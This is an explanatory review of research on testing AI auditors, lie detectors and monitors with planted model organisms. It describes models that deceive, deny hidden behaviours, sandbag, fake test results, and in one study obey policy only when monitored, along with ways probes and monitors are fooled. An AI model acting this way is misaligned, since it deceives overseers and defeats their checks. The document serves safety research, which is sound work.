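Auditing games differ in what they hide from the auditor. The four teams in Anthropic's 2025 game knew that the model had a fault but not what kind, so the game couldn't test whether they would report a fault in a model that had none. The auditor in the 2026 game had to clear models that had no fault, but knew that the fault to look for was sabotage.

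To succeed, an auditor must first suspect the hidden behaviour, through reasoning or by stumbling on evidence, and then confirm it. If *h* is the chance that the auditor suspects it and *c* is the chance that they can then confirm it, the chance of success is *h* × *c*. For an auditor who already knows the answer, *h* is 1, so only a blind game tests both steps.

Even a blind game measures *h* only for secrets that a colleague thought of. Suppose auditors come to suspect 80% of planted behaviours and confirm 90% of their correct suspicions, so that they find 72% of what the red team plants. If they would suspect only 20% of the behaviours that nobody in their field has imagined, they would find 18% of those with the same tools and skill at confirming suspicions.

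The gap could be large. In Anthropic's 2025 game, searching for text about an AI with concerning behaviours worked because the red team's documents discussed unintended AI behaviour in similar language. The auditors could try this search without knowing the planted behaviour because they knew how a colleague would probably write about it.

Marks accepts that it would be "pretty scary" to rely entirely on planted faults, and proposes adding unintended faults that people discovered after release, such as the flattery in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. No colleague invented these faults for the test, but auditors again lack a complete list to check their findings against, because nobody knows whether users found everything that was wrong.

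### Tools that don't depend on the strategy

Supporters can reply that auditors don't always need to imagine a strategy to expose it. A tool that gets a model to reveal hidden information, or flags anything odd, could work on behaviour that nobody foresaw. The human auditor in the sabotage game found many incriminating transcripts by looking at those the automated agent had rated as bizarre. In round 3 of the paired games, the blue team recovered the secret instructions by getting the model to write in what appeared to be a private scratchpad. This didn't require knowing what the instructions said.

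Anthropic's 2025 model had a similar weakness. The red team had trained it not to reveal its secret when answering as the assistant, but had not trained it to do the same when writing the user's messages. When researchers made it write both sides of the conversation, the user messages it produced sometimes contained revealing questions. Researchers could also give it a sentence about an assistant with strange habits and let it complete the explanation.

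*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the original success rates as 1.2% of samples for simulating the user and 11.4% for completing the explanation. Even the lower rate could be useful, because 100 independent samples would have about a 70% chance (1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one leak, although someone would still have to recognise it.

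Sheshadri and colleagues' own experiment shows the weakness in this reply. They trained a Llama model on the same documents and then trained it to resist an automated interrogator. Afterwards both tricks almost never worked, even though neither had been part of that training. So although the tricks didn't depend on what the model was hiding, they did depend on how well the model hid it.

Looking inside the model was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues found a single feature that became active when the model read the documents about reward-model errors and when it added needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged users to vote. They used a standard autoencoder that hadn't been trained on those documents. An auditor might have noticed that these unrelated habits had something in common before forming any theory about reward models. But in the original Llama model the feature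 responds mainly to technical and scientific text, so its meaning wouldn't have been obvious. The researchers ran no auditing game with the model and don't know whether the feature would have helped a team find the answer.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also uses planted behaviours to evaluate interpretability tools, warns that results can vary a lot with how researchers trained the model. It is also unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours will help them as much with behaviours that arise naturally. The supporters' reply succeeds only if a tool works across different behaviours and different ways of hiding them, including ways that no red team has designed.

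## The case that these tests do not yet support claims about misaligned models

Sceptics argue that nobody can yet tell whether a detector works on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that its makers couldn't demonstrate this without confidently labelled examples. They don't predict that detectors will fail on new kinds of deception, and one that works may already exist. But a developer will want evidence that a detector works before delaying a release because it raised an alarm.

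It is hard to label whether a model is lying because the label depends on what the model believed and wanted. If you know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, you can often work out the third. Biologists have a fair idea of what animals want (food, safety, mates), so they can infer an animal's beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are in doubt. The best evidence that a person is lying is usually that they act against their own words, but in a plain conversation with a model there is little to observe except talk.

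### Reflex or strategy

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception that Mitchell and Thompson introduced for animals in 1986. Camouflage is the lowest level. A stick insect, for example, misleads predators with its body and can't stop doing so. Conditioned deception comes next, as when a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then goes out to play. The dog may have no view about what its owner thinks and may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Tactical deception, the highest level, is strategic, like the poker player's bluff.

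To tell a conditioned deceiver from a tactical one, an experimenter can change what the audience seems to believe. If a dog keeps whining the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, it probably has a habit rather than a plan. Researchers can similarly alter a language model's prompt and see whether the deception changes in a sensible way, but this takes careful work for each behaviour.

One of Smith and colleagues' examples is a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. The model summarised each application, and a second copy of it made the decision from the summary. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which biased the decisions without triggering the monitor. It may have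 planned this, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some applicants with no awareness of why. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they say that only further investigation could settle the question.

A test that mixes reflexes with strategic deception can be misleading. Suppose 90 of its 100 "deceptive" cases are reflexes. A detector that catches every reflex but no strategic deception would score 90%, while one that catches only the strategic deception would score 10%. A developer worried about scheming who relied on these scores would pick the wrong detector.

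Smith and colleagues set lower-level deception aside because developers have other ways to deal with it, not because it is harmless. Flattery, for instance, shows up in a model's behaviour, so a developer can measure it and train it away, whereas a strategic deceiver might behave well whenever anyone was measuring.

### Playing a part

Researchers have often found it hard to make a chatbot deceive anyone, so they put it in a story where deception makes sense. MASK, a 2025 benchmark of honesty, contains many such stories. In one, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. An incident has occurred that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied that they were, and its reply also described the agent snapping to attention and holding the President's gaze.

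MASK would label that reply dishonest because it contradicts facts in the prompt. But Gemini seems to have treated the prompt as a fiction exercise, and a novelist who writes a lying character isn't deceiving the reader. If the model didn't intend to mislead anyone, a detector of deceptive intent would be correct not to flag the reply, but the benchmark would count this as a miss.

To test whether models treat these stories as real, Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether each prompt was likely to appear in deployment, and included real prompts from people who build AI applications for comparison. All the models except Gemma, the smallest, rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than the real prompts. Because a yes-or-no question can itself prompt suspicion, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's writer. It very often guessed an AI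 safety researcher or an AI engineer for MASK, but seldom did so for the real prompts. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because a model that recognises a fiction when asked may not have considered this while answering the original prompt.

The line between acting and sincerity is arguably less clear for a language model than for a person. An actor has a self to go back to, but a language model learned to imitate every sort of writer, and the helpful assistant is the character its developers trained it to play by default. The important question for safety is whether the model would drop a deceptive role once real harm was at stake. The test cases don't answer it, because that would take either real stakes or a scenario convincing enough to pass for them, and most of MASK was unconvincing to the models.

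### False but sincere

Test designers often find out what a model believes by asking it in a neutral setting. They then assume that it holds the same belief during the test, and count any statement that contradicts it as a lie. Smith and colleagues tried this with a prompt telling Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini said that it was Qwen and kept saying so under ordinary questioning. The researchers could get it to identify itself as Gemini again only by giving it convincing evidence or using contrived prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

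When Smith and colleagues instead told Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen, a simple invitation to stop role-playing was enough to make it drop the claim. The same invitation almost always worked on the characters in MASK. They conclude that the plain prompt, without "pretend", probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake, and a test that labelled the claim a lie would penalise any detector that correctly classified it as honest. Obviously fictional identities didn't have this effect, so plausibility seemed to matter. Other models may react differently.

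Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) later found a similar result with historical characters in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They prompted a Llama model to be figures such as Darwin, whose contemporaries thought light travelled through an ether. The model adopted the identity every time they checked. But a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones still scored the character's outdated beliefs much like other falsehoods on the same topics. So the model seems to have been playing a part, as one might expect when it has no reason to think it really is Darwin.

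The probe is imperfect evidence because, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, it may respond to how likely a statement sounds rather than to whether the model believes it. They also placed the statements in the user's message, so the probe wasn't applied to falsehoods that the model had produced itself. Even taken at face value, the two experiments suggest that some prompts produce acting and others seem to change the model's beliefs. A test-maker would still have to find out which happens for each prompt and each model.

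### Ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five ways to get better test cases. They think all of them are worth pursuing and none is enough.

Researchers could set aside intent and test for known falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) bases its tests on this definition. Such falsehoods are easier to produce than strategic deception, and researchers can establish what a model believes about many plain facts by asking in several ways. But they still have to decide whether statements the model makes while playing a character count as false, and whether the prompt changed what the model believes.

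von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, settled the matter by decree. They counted any statement that contradicts what the ordinary assistant believes as a lie, even if the model makes it in character. They then asked three models factual questions, both as the ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther, and ran earlier truth and lie probes on the answers. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a true answer above a false one, so that 0.5 is a coin toss. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94.

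In that test, every false answer came with a character prompt and every true one came without, so a probe could score well just by detecting the character. When the researchers put both kinds of answer under the same character prompt, one probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which is below chance. They also wrote questions where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it, and all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on these. The probes had apparently learned to detect obedience to instructions, which usually accompanies honesty in their training data.

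Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that separated truth from obedience, and it scored about 0.98 with and without the shared prompt. So clean labels help, and a better test revealed the fault. The researchers expect that other confusions remain. On a newer model, one of the earlier probes scored almost perfectly on all their tests for known confusions, but only 0.17 when true and false answers shared a character prompt.

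A detector can also score well by checking facts. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, did well by having a small, trusted model answer each question from its own knowledge and compare the tested model's claims with that answer. The group wondered how far this counted as lie detection. The method would be of little use against a model that can answer questions that the trusted model cannot. It also would not catch an agent that misleads by omitting information from a report, since the report may contain no false statement to check.

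**Labels from the chain of thought.** When a model writes that it intends to mislead, the label "deceptive" is in little doubt. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, noted that its answer must not look too accurate. Smith and colleagues consider this way of labeling sound for the models of 2025, which struggled to carry out complex deception without writing out their reasoning. But any deception the model doesn't write down gets labeled "honest", so a detector that only picks up talk of deception would look perfect when tested against these labels.

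*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a circularity in building such tests. To confirm that a model secretly believes the opposite of what it says, a researcher must already have some way of detecting the lie. Test sets can therefore contain only lies that somebody could detect in at least one setting. They can't include lies that no existing method would reveal, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

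To make a model organism, researchers can try to train a model to hold a belief and deny it, so that they know from the start what it believes. They still have to check that the belief took hold, and having done the training gives them no special way to check. The better the model is at hiding its belief, the harder this becomes. Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs that affect more than what a model says about itself. For example, a model that secretly believes its user is a woman may reveal this by using feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French.

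Agents act as well as talk, so researchers can again use the kind of evidence that biologists rely on. If a coding agent rewrites a failing test and then reports that the program works, its actions contradict its words. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying such cases in real use. But real cases have more possible explanations than constructed ones, and many of the real cases are probably habits that training happened to reward. In 2025 they thought it quite possible that no model at the time deceived strategically in natural settings.

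A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a reason to expect this of tools that read a model's internal activity. To keep a false story consistent across many situations, a model probably has to track both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth, and a probe could look for that.

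Smith and colleagues argue that regular behaviour needn't have a common internal cause. A chess program may often play discovered attacks (moving one piece to open a line for another) without any component that represents them, because it finds each one afresh by searching through possible moves. A model's deception could similarly lack a common internal cause. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found that the detectors they had trained barely beat simple prompting on unfamiliar cases. The FAR.AI team itself describes the question of when to trust such tools on unfamiliar data as under-explored. Even if a detector did generalise to strategic deception, researchers would still need examples of strategic deception to confirm it.

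### What a clean result is worth

The same doubts apply to alignment assessments, the broader tests that developers and outside bodies use to judge whether a model has harmful inclinations. AISI found no sabotage of research when it tested Anthropic's Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5. It called this encouraging, but added that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that AISI's method might not catch this.

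How reassuring a clean result should be depends on the share of misaligned models that the assessment would catch. Call that share *d*, and let *p* be the chance, before the test, that the model is misaligned. If the assessment never accuses a sound model, the chance that a model with a clean result is misaligned is

*p* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *p* × *d*).

Suppose the chance *p* that a model is misaligned is 10% before the assessment. If the assessment catches 90% of misaligned models (*d* = 90%), a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If it catches 20%, the chance is still about 8%. A developer who doesn't know *d* can't tell which of these figures is closer to the truth.

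A developer can argue that *d* is high in two main ways. One is to show that the model lacks the ability to fool the assessment, perhaps because it can't recognise a test or can't plan a deception without writing the plan down. Capability tests are supposed to provide this evidence, but a misaligned model might deliberately underperform on them. The measurements are also uncertain. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the quality of 19 studies of dangerous properties in models released up to mid-2025. On situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, the evidence leaned slightly against the models having it. With stricter scoring it would have leaned strongly against, and with more generous scoring it could have leaned the other way. Gemini's guesses about who had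 written the MASK prompts also suggest that models in 2025 were capable of recognising a test.

The alternative is to count how many known misaligned models the assessment catches, as auditing games do. This gives a measured value of *d*, but only for planted faults such as those in Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs, which nobody had trained to evade an audit. A developer who applies that value to a model that might be scheming assumes that planted faults are at least as hard to catch as real scheming, and Smith and colleagues' objections to the labels make that assumption hard to defend.

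A model can also do well on almost every case and fail on the one that matters. The FAR.AI team built a monitor that judged the safety of nearly all transcripts accurately, but always declared a transcript safe if a copy of the same model had helped with bioweapons in it. An ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed this failure.

This scepticism applies to alarming results too. Uuk and colleagues found that none of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real deployment. They rated the evidence that models are capable of strategic deception as only "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence was limited, not that the risk was low. One reason was that a model that schemes under an artificial prompt may be matching a pattern. They suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to run tests realistic enough to give stronger evidence about the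 most dangerous properties.

### What imperfect tests can still do

Defenders of the tests can accept much of this and still find them useful. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The "strong hope" is that a detector could support claims such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They consider this well out of reach for current methods. The "weak hope", which they still find plausible, is that a detector could help auditors find problems, even if it actually detects general misbehaviour.

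The weak hope may only require knowing which tools work better than others. In *AuditBench*, an AI auditor that could only chat with the models identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. When it had a helper that wrote many varied openings for the model to complete, the rate rose to 58%. A technique meant to make models more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced useful evidence when researchers tested them alone but didn't help the auditor, which sometimes neglected them or couldn't pick out the useful parts. These findings would be useful to an audit team whether or not the planted behaviours were strategic.

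Rankings of tools also depend on how the test models were trained. The helper's advantage came mostly from models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and largely disappeared for models that learned from example conversations and then had tougher training against confessing. A developer who chooses tools by their average score is assuming that real misalignment is more like that of the models trained on documents.

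Detectors may also be useful even if they don't convince everyone. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* points out that researchers could use a detector to develop and compare ways of removing misalignment, and that employees persuaded by the detector's evidence could change what they work on.

Smith and colleagues call the benchmarks they criticise highly valuable, and note that errors in individual labels matter less when MASK is used for its original purpose, comparing how honest different models are. They also think it should be possible in principle to identify strategic deception in AI systems, since people can identify it in intelligent animals.

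One proposed test avoids labelling individual lies. Two equally skilled models play a game in which lying sometimes helps a player win, and only one of them has a lie detector. Without the detector, each should win about half the time. If the player with the detector wins clearly more often, the detector is providing useful information. Researchers would have to vary the game, because a detector could otherwise learn something specific to that game, such as which player has the role that rewards lying. They would also have to show that the detector does better than reading the other player's chain of thought. Even then, a lie told to win a game may differ from one that a model tells its developers to protect a goal of its own.

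## Whether planted deception resembles deception that arises in training

A monitor works from traces, such as a model's written reasoning or changes in its internal activity when it lies. A planted secret is a fair test of a monitor only if it leaves the same traces as a secret that a model acquired in ordinary training. Cashiers who practise on forged banknotes from the office printer may just learn to recognise office paper, so a high practice score would be weak evidence that they could spot a professional forger's notes.

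### Ways to plant a behaviour

The simplest way to plant deception is to instruct a model to deceive, then hide the instruction from the monitor. This takes little effort and works on most models, but the model is only following an instruction.

A second way is to train the model on demonstrations, which are conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour. Usually another model is instructed to write them, and training on them puts the behaviour into the trained model's weights. The third way is to train the model on thousands of invented articles and reports that describe it as having the behaviour, as Anthropic did at the start of its 2025 auditing game. The model then comes to act as they describe. Models trained in either way may admit the behaviour when asked, so researchers often train them further to deny it.

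Ward (2026), in *Three types of model organism*, calls a model organism "constructed" if researchers optimised it directly for the property they wanted to study, using methods that no developer would use to build a product. To create a "natural" organism, researchers make a plausible change to an ordinary training process and observe what happens. Most models in auditing games are constructed.

### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

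Cooney and colleagues compared lies that models told under instruction with lies that researchers had trained into them. For the instructed lies, they used trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, then gave the model one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty or one of 64 that ordered, pressured or otherwise led it to lie. They tested 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four of their lie detectors tended to do better on the more capable ones.

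For the trained lies, the researchers built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models. Some secretly assumed that the user was a man, or that the user was a woman. Others gave wrong answers on purpose to maths questions in English, invented citations about AI safety, or praised everything an Anthropic researcher showed them. Each model discussed its secret in its chain of thought and denied it in its answer. To make each one, the researchers wrote instructions describing the secret and had the original model answer about 2,000 questions while following them. A second model made small corrections to the transcripts. The researchers then trained the Qwen model on the corrected transcripts with the instructions removed.

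The researchers wanted evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said, so they kept only transcripts whose reasoning showed clear signs of the secret belief. A model trained on such reasoning might merely recite it, so they also tested the models on tasks unlike those in training, such as French translations whose grammar depends on the speaker's sex and a maths problem disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. The gender models acted on the planted belief in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other. On 94% of the new questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. Even a model that fully held the belief wouldn't reach 100%, because it could often give a reasonable answer without using the belief.

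The table gives the balanced accuracy of the four detectors. The figures for the first three are medians.

| Detector | What it reads | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts probe | Internal activity during the answer, after training on true and false facts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Internal activity as the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | How strongly the model leans to yes or no on 50 irrelevant questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
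| Reasoning judge | The whole transcript, including the chain of thought | 0.95 and 0.97 on the two base models | 0.82 |

The first three detectors lost most or all of their advantage over chance. But balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, and the researchers had set a strict one that flagged only 1% of ordinary answers. The facts probe still had a 75% chance of scoring a random trained lie above a random honest answer, down from 91%. So its scores still partly separated lies from honest answers, though not well enough to be useful at that threshold.

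The comparison also varies the subject of the lies, since the instructed models lied about trivia and the trained ones lied about themselves. To separate the effect of training from that of subject, Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen model the original instructions for the gender secret. The facts probe and the unrelated-questions method scored about 0.50 on this version too, so they failed on this secret even without training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its drop in score. The clearest evidence that training a lie into a model makes the lie harder to detect therefore comes from one detector, on one kind of secret and one base model.

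The reasoning judge's score of 0.82 is inflated because the judge reads the chain of thought, and the researchers kept only transcripts in which the chain of thought revealed the model's belief. The score doesn't show how well the judge would do against a model that lies without writing about it. It may do worse, since in the trivia test it scored only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason at length before answering.

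### Proving that a planted lie is a lie

This bias is hard to avoid, because a red team can verify only lies that it can already detect in some setting. Cooney and colleagues got round this circularity by making the model's belief visible in its reasoning but not in its final answer. This is a fair test of a detector that sees only the answer, but it gives the judge an unfair advantage.

Testing only lies that a red team can verify may also favour the probes. Cooney and colleagues suggest that a lie several methods can detect may be easier for other methods to detect too. For example, a model that spells out its secret in its reasoning might represent the secret more strongly in its internal activity than a model that never mentions it. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and the comparison would need lies that no red team can verify.

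Skipping the check creates the opposite problem. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Some of the organisms' makers had checked only that the behaviour appeared. Many of the organisms were also versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which reports on itself unreliably even without a planted behaviour. When asked about four of the behaviours in *AuditBench*, the ordinary Llama falsely confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. If a model doesn't know about its planted behaviour, its denial is sincere and a lie detector would be right to clear it, as with Gemini's claim to be Qwen.

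Some planted models may not have stable beliefs. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked models 175 short, clear questions 20 times each and counted how many incompatible positions each model took on each question. Frontier models nearly always took only one. When asked who it was, GPT-4.1 took the same position all 20 times, but a version that other researchers had trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. It is hard to say what such a model believes about itself, and a belief check that sampled it only once could record any of the five as its belief.

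These models come from research on broad misalignment rather than deception, and the two least consistent had also become noticeably worse at school maths. Mixing harmless data into the training of two other models restored their consistency. A red team can probably avoid the problem in some cases, but it has to ask a model the same question many times to check.

### One behaviour planted four ways

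*AuditBench* does not need to establish what a model believes, because its AI auditor only has to name the hidden behaviour. It planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. Half of the models learned from 3,000 example conversations showing the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests that had revealed the behaviour. *AuditBench* then trained each model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by a tougher method that also penalised confessions.

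The auditor succeeded most often with models that had learned from documents and had the gentler training. Averaged over all the sets of tools, it named the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on these models, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the tougher training. The behaviours, the base model and the auditor were the same in both cases.

With the best tool, the helper that writes varied openings for the model to continue, the auditor succeeded in 58.0% of attempts overall, but in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts on the two groups of document-trained models. Since the four groups are the same size, its average on the conversation-trained models must have been about 31% (4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6 = 62.8, divided by two). The makers would therefore have reported a success rate of about 85% for the same tool on the same 14 behaviours if they had used only documents,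 and about 31% if they had used only conversations.

The planting method also affects which tools appear useful. Tools that examine or alter the model's internal activity raised the auditor's average from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the gentler training, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the tougher training. A developer who read only the first result might adopt tools that make the auditor worse on models with the tougher training.

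Every score from a test with planted deception depends partly on how the deception was planted, so any report of the score should state the planting method alongside the miss rate and the false alarm rate. *AuditBench* says it is unclear which of its four planting methods best approximates a future model with real hidden aims, and warns that a benchmark built on a single method could create false confidence.

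### Leaks from the training data

The best tool probably succeeds partly because models reveal their training data. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar text when given an opening and no conversation to respond to. Models trained on conversations can reveal their training data too. One *AuditBench* model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the auditor's tool made it write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor worked out the rest of the behaviour from there. With that tool, the auditor succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts on the conversation-trained version with the gentler training.

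Other researchers, commenting on *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal note by the research group Arcadia Alignment, report that a tool built to exploit such leaks finds the behaviour in 73% of *AuditBench* attempts on average. It succeeds in nearly all attempts on document-trained models. The researchers consider this a flaw in the models because they expect future deceptive models not to leak this way. A model that learned to deceive because deception was rewarded in training would have no training documents about its secret to reproduce.

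Planting a behaviour also leaves traces inside the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 organisms with the models they were made from. They ran both versions on random web text unrelated to the planted behaviour and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens (words or parts of words). When they added that difference back into an organism's activity, its output began to resemble its training data. One organism, trained to give risky financial advice, then answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by talking about high-growth stocks.

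An AI investigator with these clues did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as well at identifying the details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the marks are a form of overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of a small, uniform dataset. When they mixed unrelated text into the training data, most of the marks disappeared, but the model sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well.

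That remedy proved unreliable. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that every version of a quirk appeared about equally often, which *AuditBench*'s makers had not done. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words. Mixing in unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

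Two other changes had a more consistent effect. When the quirk was worked into the data that the model's original developers had used for a late stage of its training, the oracle identified it in 10.8% of tests, against 41.1% across all the directly trained models. When a fresh model was trained on the answers of an existing organism, the oracle identified the quirk in 16.3% of tests. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the second model learns the quirk from the first one's ordinary style of writing and is never trained on the odd data that first planted it.

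The researchers expect quirks that enter even earlier in training to be harder still to find, but they didn't test this. Their models had only about a billion parameters, and a quirk such as a fondness for submarines is very different from strategic deception. Still, the direction of the result is worrying for anyone who relies on such tools, because planting a quirk more realistically usually made it harder to read. The tools also worked best when the researchers could compare a model organism with the original model, and a real model may have no clean earlier version to compare it with.

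### When planting makes a model harder to audit

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that artificial secrets aren't always easier to find. Planting a behaviour can damage a model's general abilities, and a damaged model may give an auditor less to examine. In one set of models made by other researchers, each model used a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car and had been trained to answer only "yes" or "no". When asked to explain its decision, one of these models gave no reasons. A less damaged version with the same rule could produce an explanation for the auditor to examine.

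Wang and colleagues then trained their own models to make biased medical decisions, for example by choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Among the models with this racial bias, those that had kept more of their medical knowledge revealed the bias more often, both in their reasoning and in a readout of their internal activity. Among models with a bias about women, those that had kept more of their conversational skill revealed less in the readout. These are correlations, so damage may not have caused the differences. Even so, knowing only that an organism is damaged isn't enough to predict whether a healthier one would be easier or harder to audit.

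Training a model not to confess could also make a planted secret harder to find than a natural one. Red teams add this training because they worry about models that hide their aims competently. Ordinary training may not teach a model to hide its aims so thoroughly, and a model that learned to deceive by accident might still talk freely about its deception.

### A model that nobody taught to deceive

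In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) came closer to deception that arises in training. They trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to want to help as many people as possible over time, to treat rules as means to an end, and to understand how monitoring works. None of the training material showed a model behaving differently when watched.

They then rewarded the model for following company policies that served users badly. In one task, a sales agent had to push an expensive plan on customers who needed only the free one. Every rewarded session was monitored, so a model that obeyed only when monitored would have earned the same reward as one that always obeyed. The model moved towards obeying only when monitored. Before this stage, the gap between its obedience in monitored and unmonitored sessions was between 1 and 18 percentage points, depending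 on the task. Afterwards, the average gap was between 43 and 95 points. Its behaviour under monitoring had become misleading about its behaviour elsewhere, which is the kind of misreporting that worries developers most.

A comparison model without the implanted traits showed no such pattern in two of the three tasks. In the third it showed some, apparently because it was following policy rather than reasoning about who was watching. So the reward alone didn't produce the behaviour. The researchers had also picked traits they expected to produce it, and had worded the requests to bring out as much of this reasoning as possible. They call the model natural because each element could plausibly arise in ordinary training, but they chose the elements themselves.

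The model's reasoning was easy to read, and it cited oversight as a motive for obeying in 92% to 100% of the monitored sessions in which it obeyed. A monitor that read the chain of thought would probably have caught this, but a check of the model's behaviour in monitored sessions would have shown only that it obeyed. Nobody knows whether a monitor tuned on planted deception would detect this kind, because Mitrani Hadida and colleagues have not yet run their planned tests of probes and reasoning monitors on the model.

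### Which way the results lean

Some tools get a model to reproduce its training data, or compare its internal activity with that of an earlier version. These tools will probably do better on planted secrets than on natural ones. The leaks in *AuditBench*, the marks that Minder and colleagues found and the fall under more realistic training all support this. Scores on instructed lies probably also overstate how well a detector will catch trained ones, though the evidence is weaker than the falls in Cooney and colleagues' results first suggest.

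For monitors that read reasoning, the direction of any bias depends on whether real deceivers write down what they are doing. A test that keeps only readable lies overstates such a monitor's success if some real lies are unreadable, though only slightly if nearly all are readable. In one example, the Kimi model's deception stayed readable when nobody had trained the model to hide it. That example can't show what would happen if a developer's training penalised incriminating reasoning, deliberately or not.

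Probes are the hardest case, since they could do either worse or better against deception that arises in training. Cooney and colleagues' model organisms learned from transcripts that another copy of the model had produced under instruction, so their lies may resemble instructed lies more than natural ones would, and the probes may do even worse in real use. But Cooney and colleagues also suggest that the most dangerous misaligned models may have to stay aware of their aim across many situations to carry out a plan. Such a model could represent its secret more clearly than one that learned it from 2,000 questions, which might make a probe work better. No experiment has yet shown which effect is larger.

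Until one does, a developer has better reason to plan around a tool's score on the hardest planting method than around its average. In *AuditBench*, that would mean expecting the auditor to name the hidden behaviour in roughly one attempt in five, though it managed about half on the easiest method. The rate could be lower still for deception that arises in training, because in all four methods researchers decided beforehand what the model should hide.

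## Whether detection carries over to strategies the monitor was not built on

Besides deciding how to plant deception, a red team has to decide which cases to keep from the monitor's builders. A good score on those cases can mean a lot or very little, depending on which ones the team chose.

### Examples, families and settings

Suppose a team is building a monitor for coding agents that fake their test results. In some of the team's transcripts the agent rewrites the tests, and in others it copies the expected answers into the program. If the team holds out a random fifth of the transcripts, a high score on them shows only that the monitor can detect the kinds of faking it was built on. If the team instead tunes the monitor only on rewritten tests and then tries it on copied answers, success suggests that the monitor has learned something the two methods have in common.

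The team could also hold out a whole setting by borrowing transcripts from another laboratory with different tasks, tools and labelling methods. This tests whether the monitor depends on peculiarities of one team's data, but not necessarily whether it detects new strategies, because both laboratories may have collected the same ones.

A monitor's scores on held-out examples can differ a lot from its scores on held-out settings. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined public datasets of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the system that scores it without doing the intended task. The study trained a small language model to recognise reward hacking and measured its ranking score, the probability that it rates a bad case above a good one (guessing gives 0.5).

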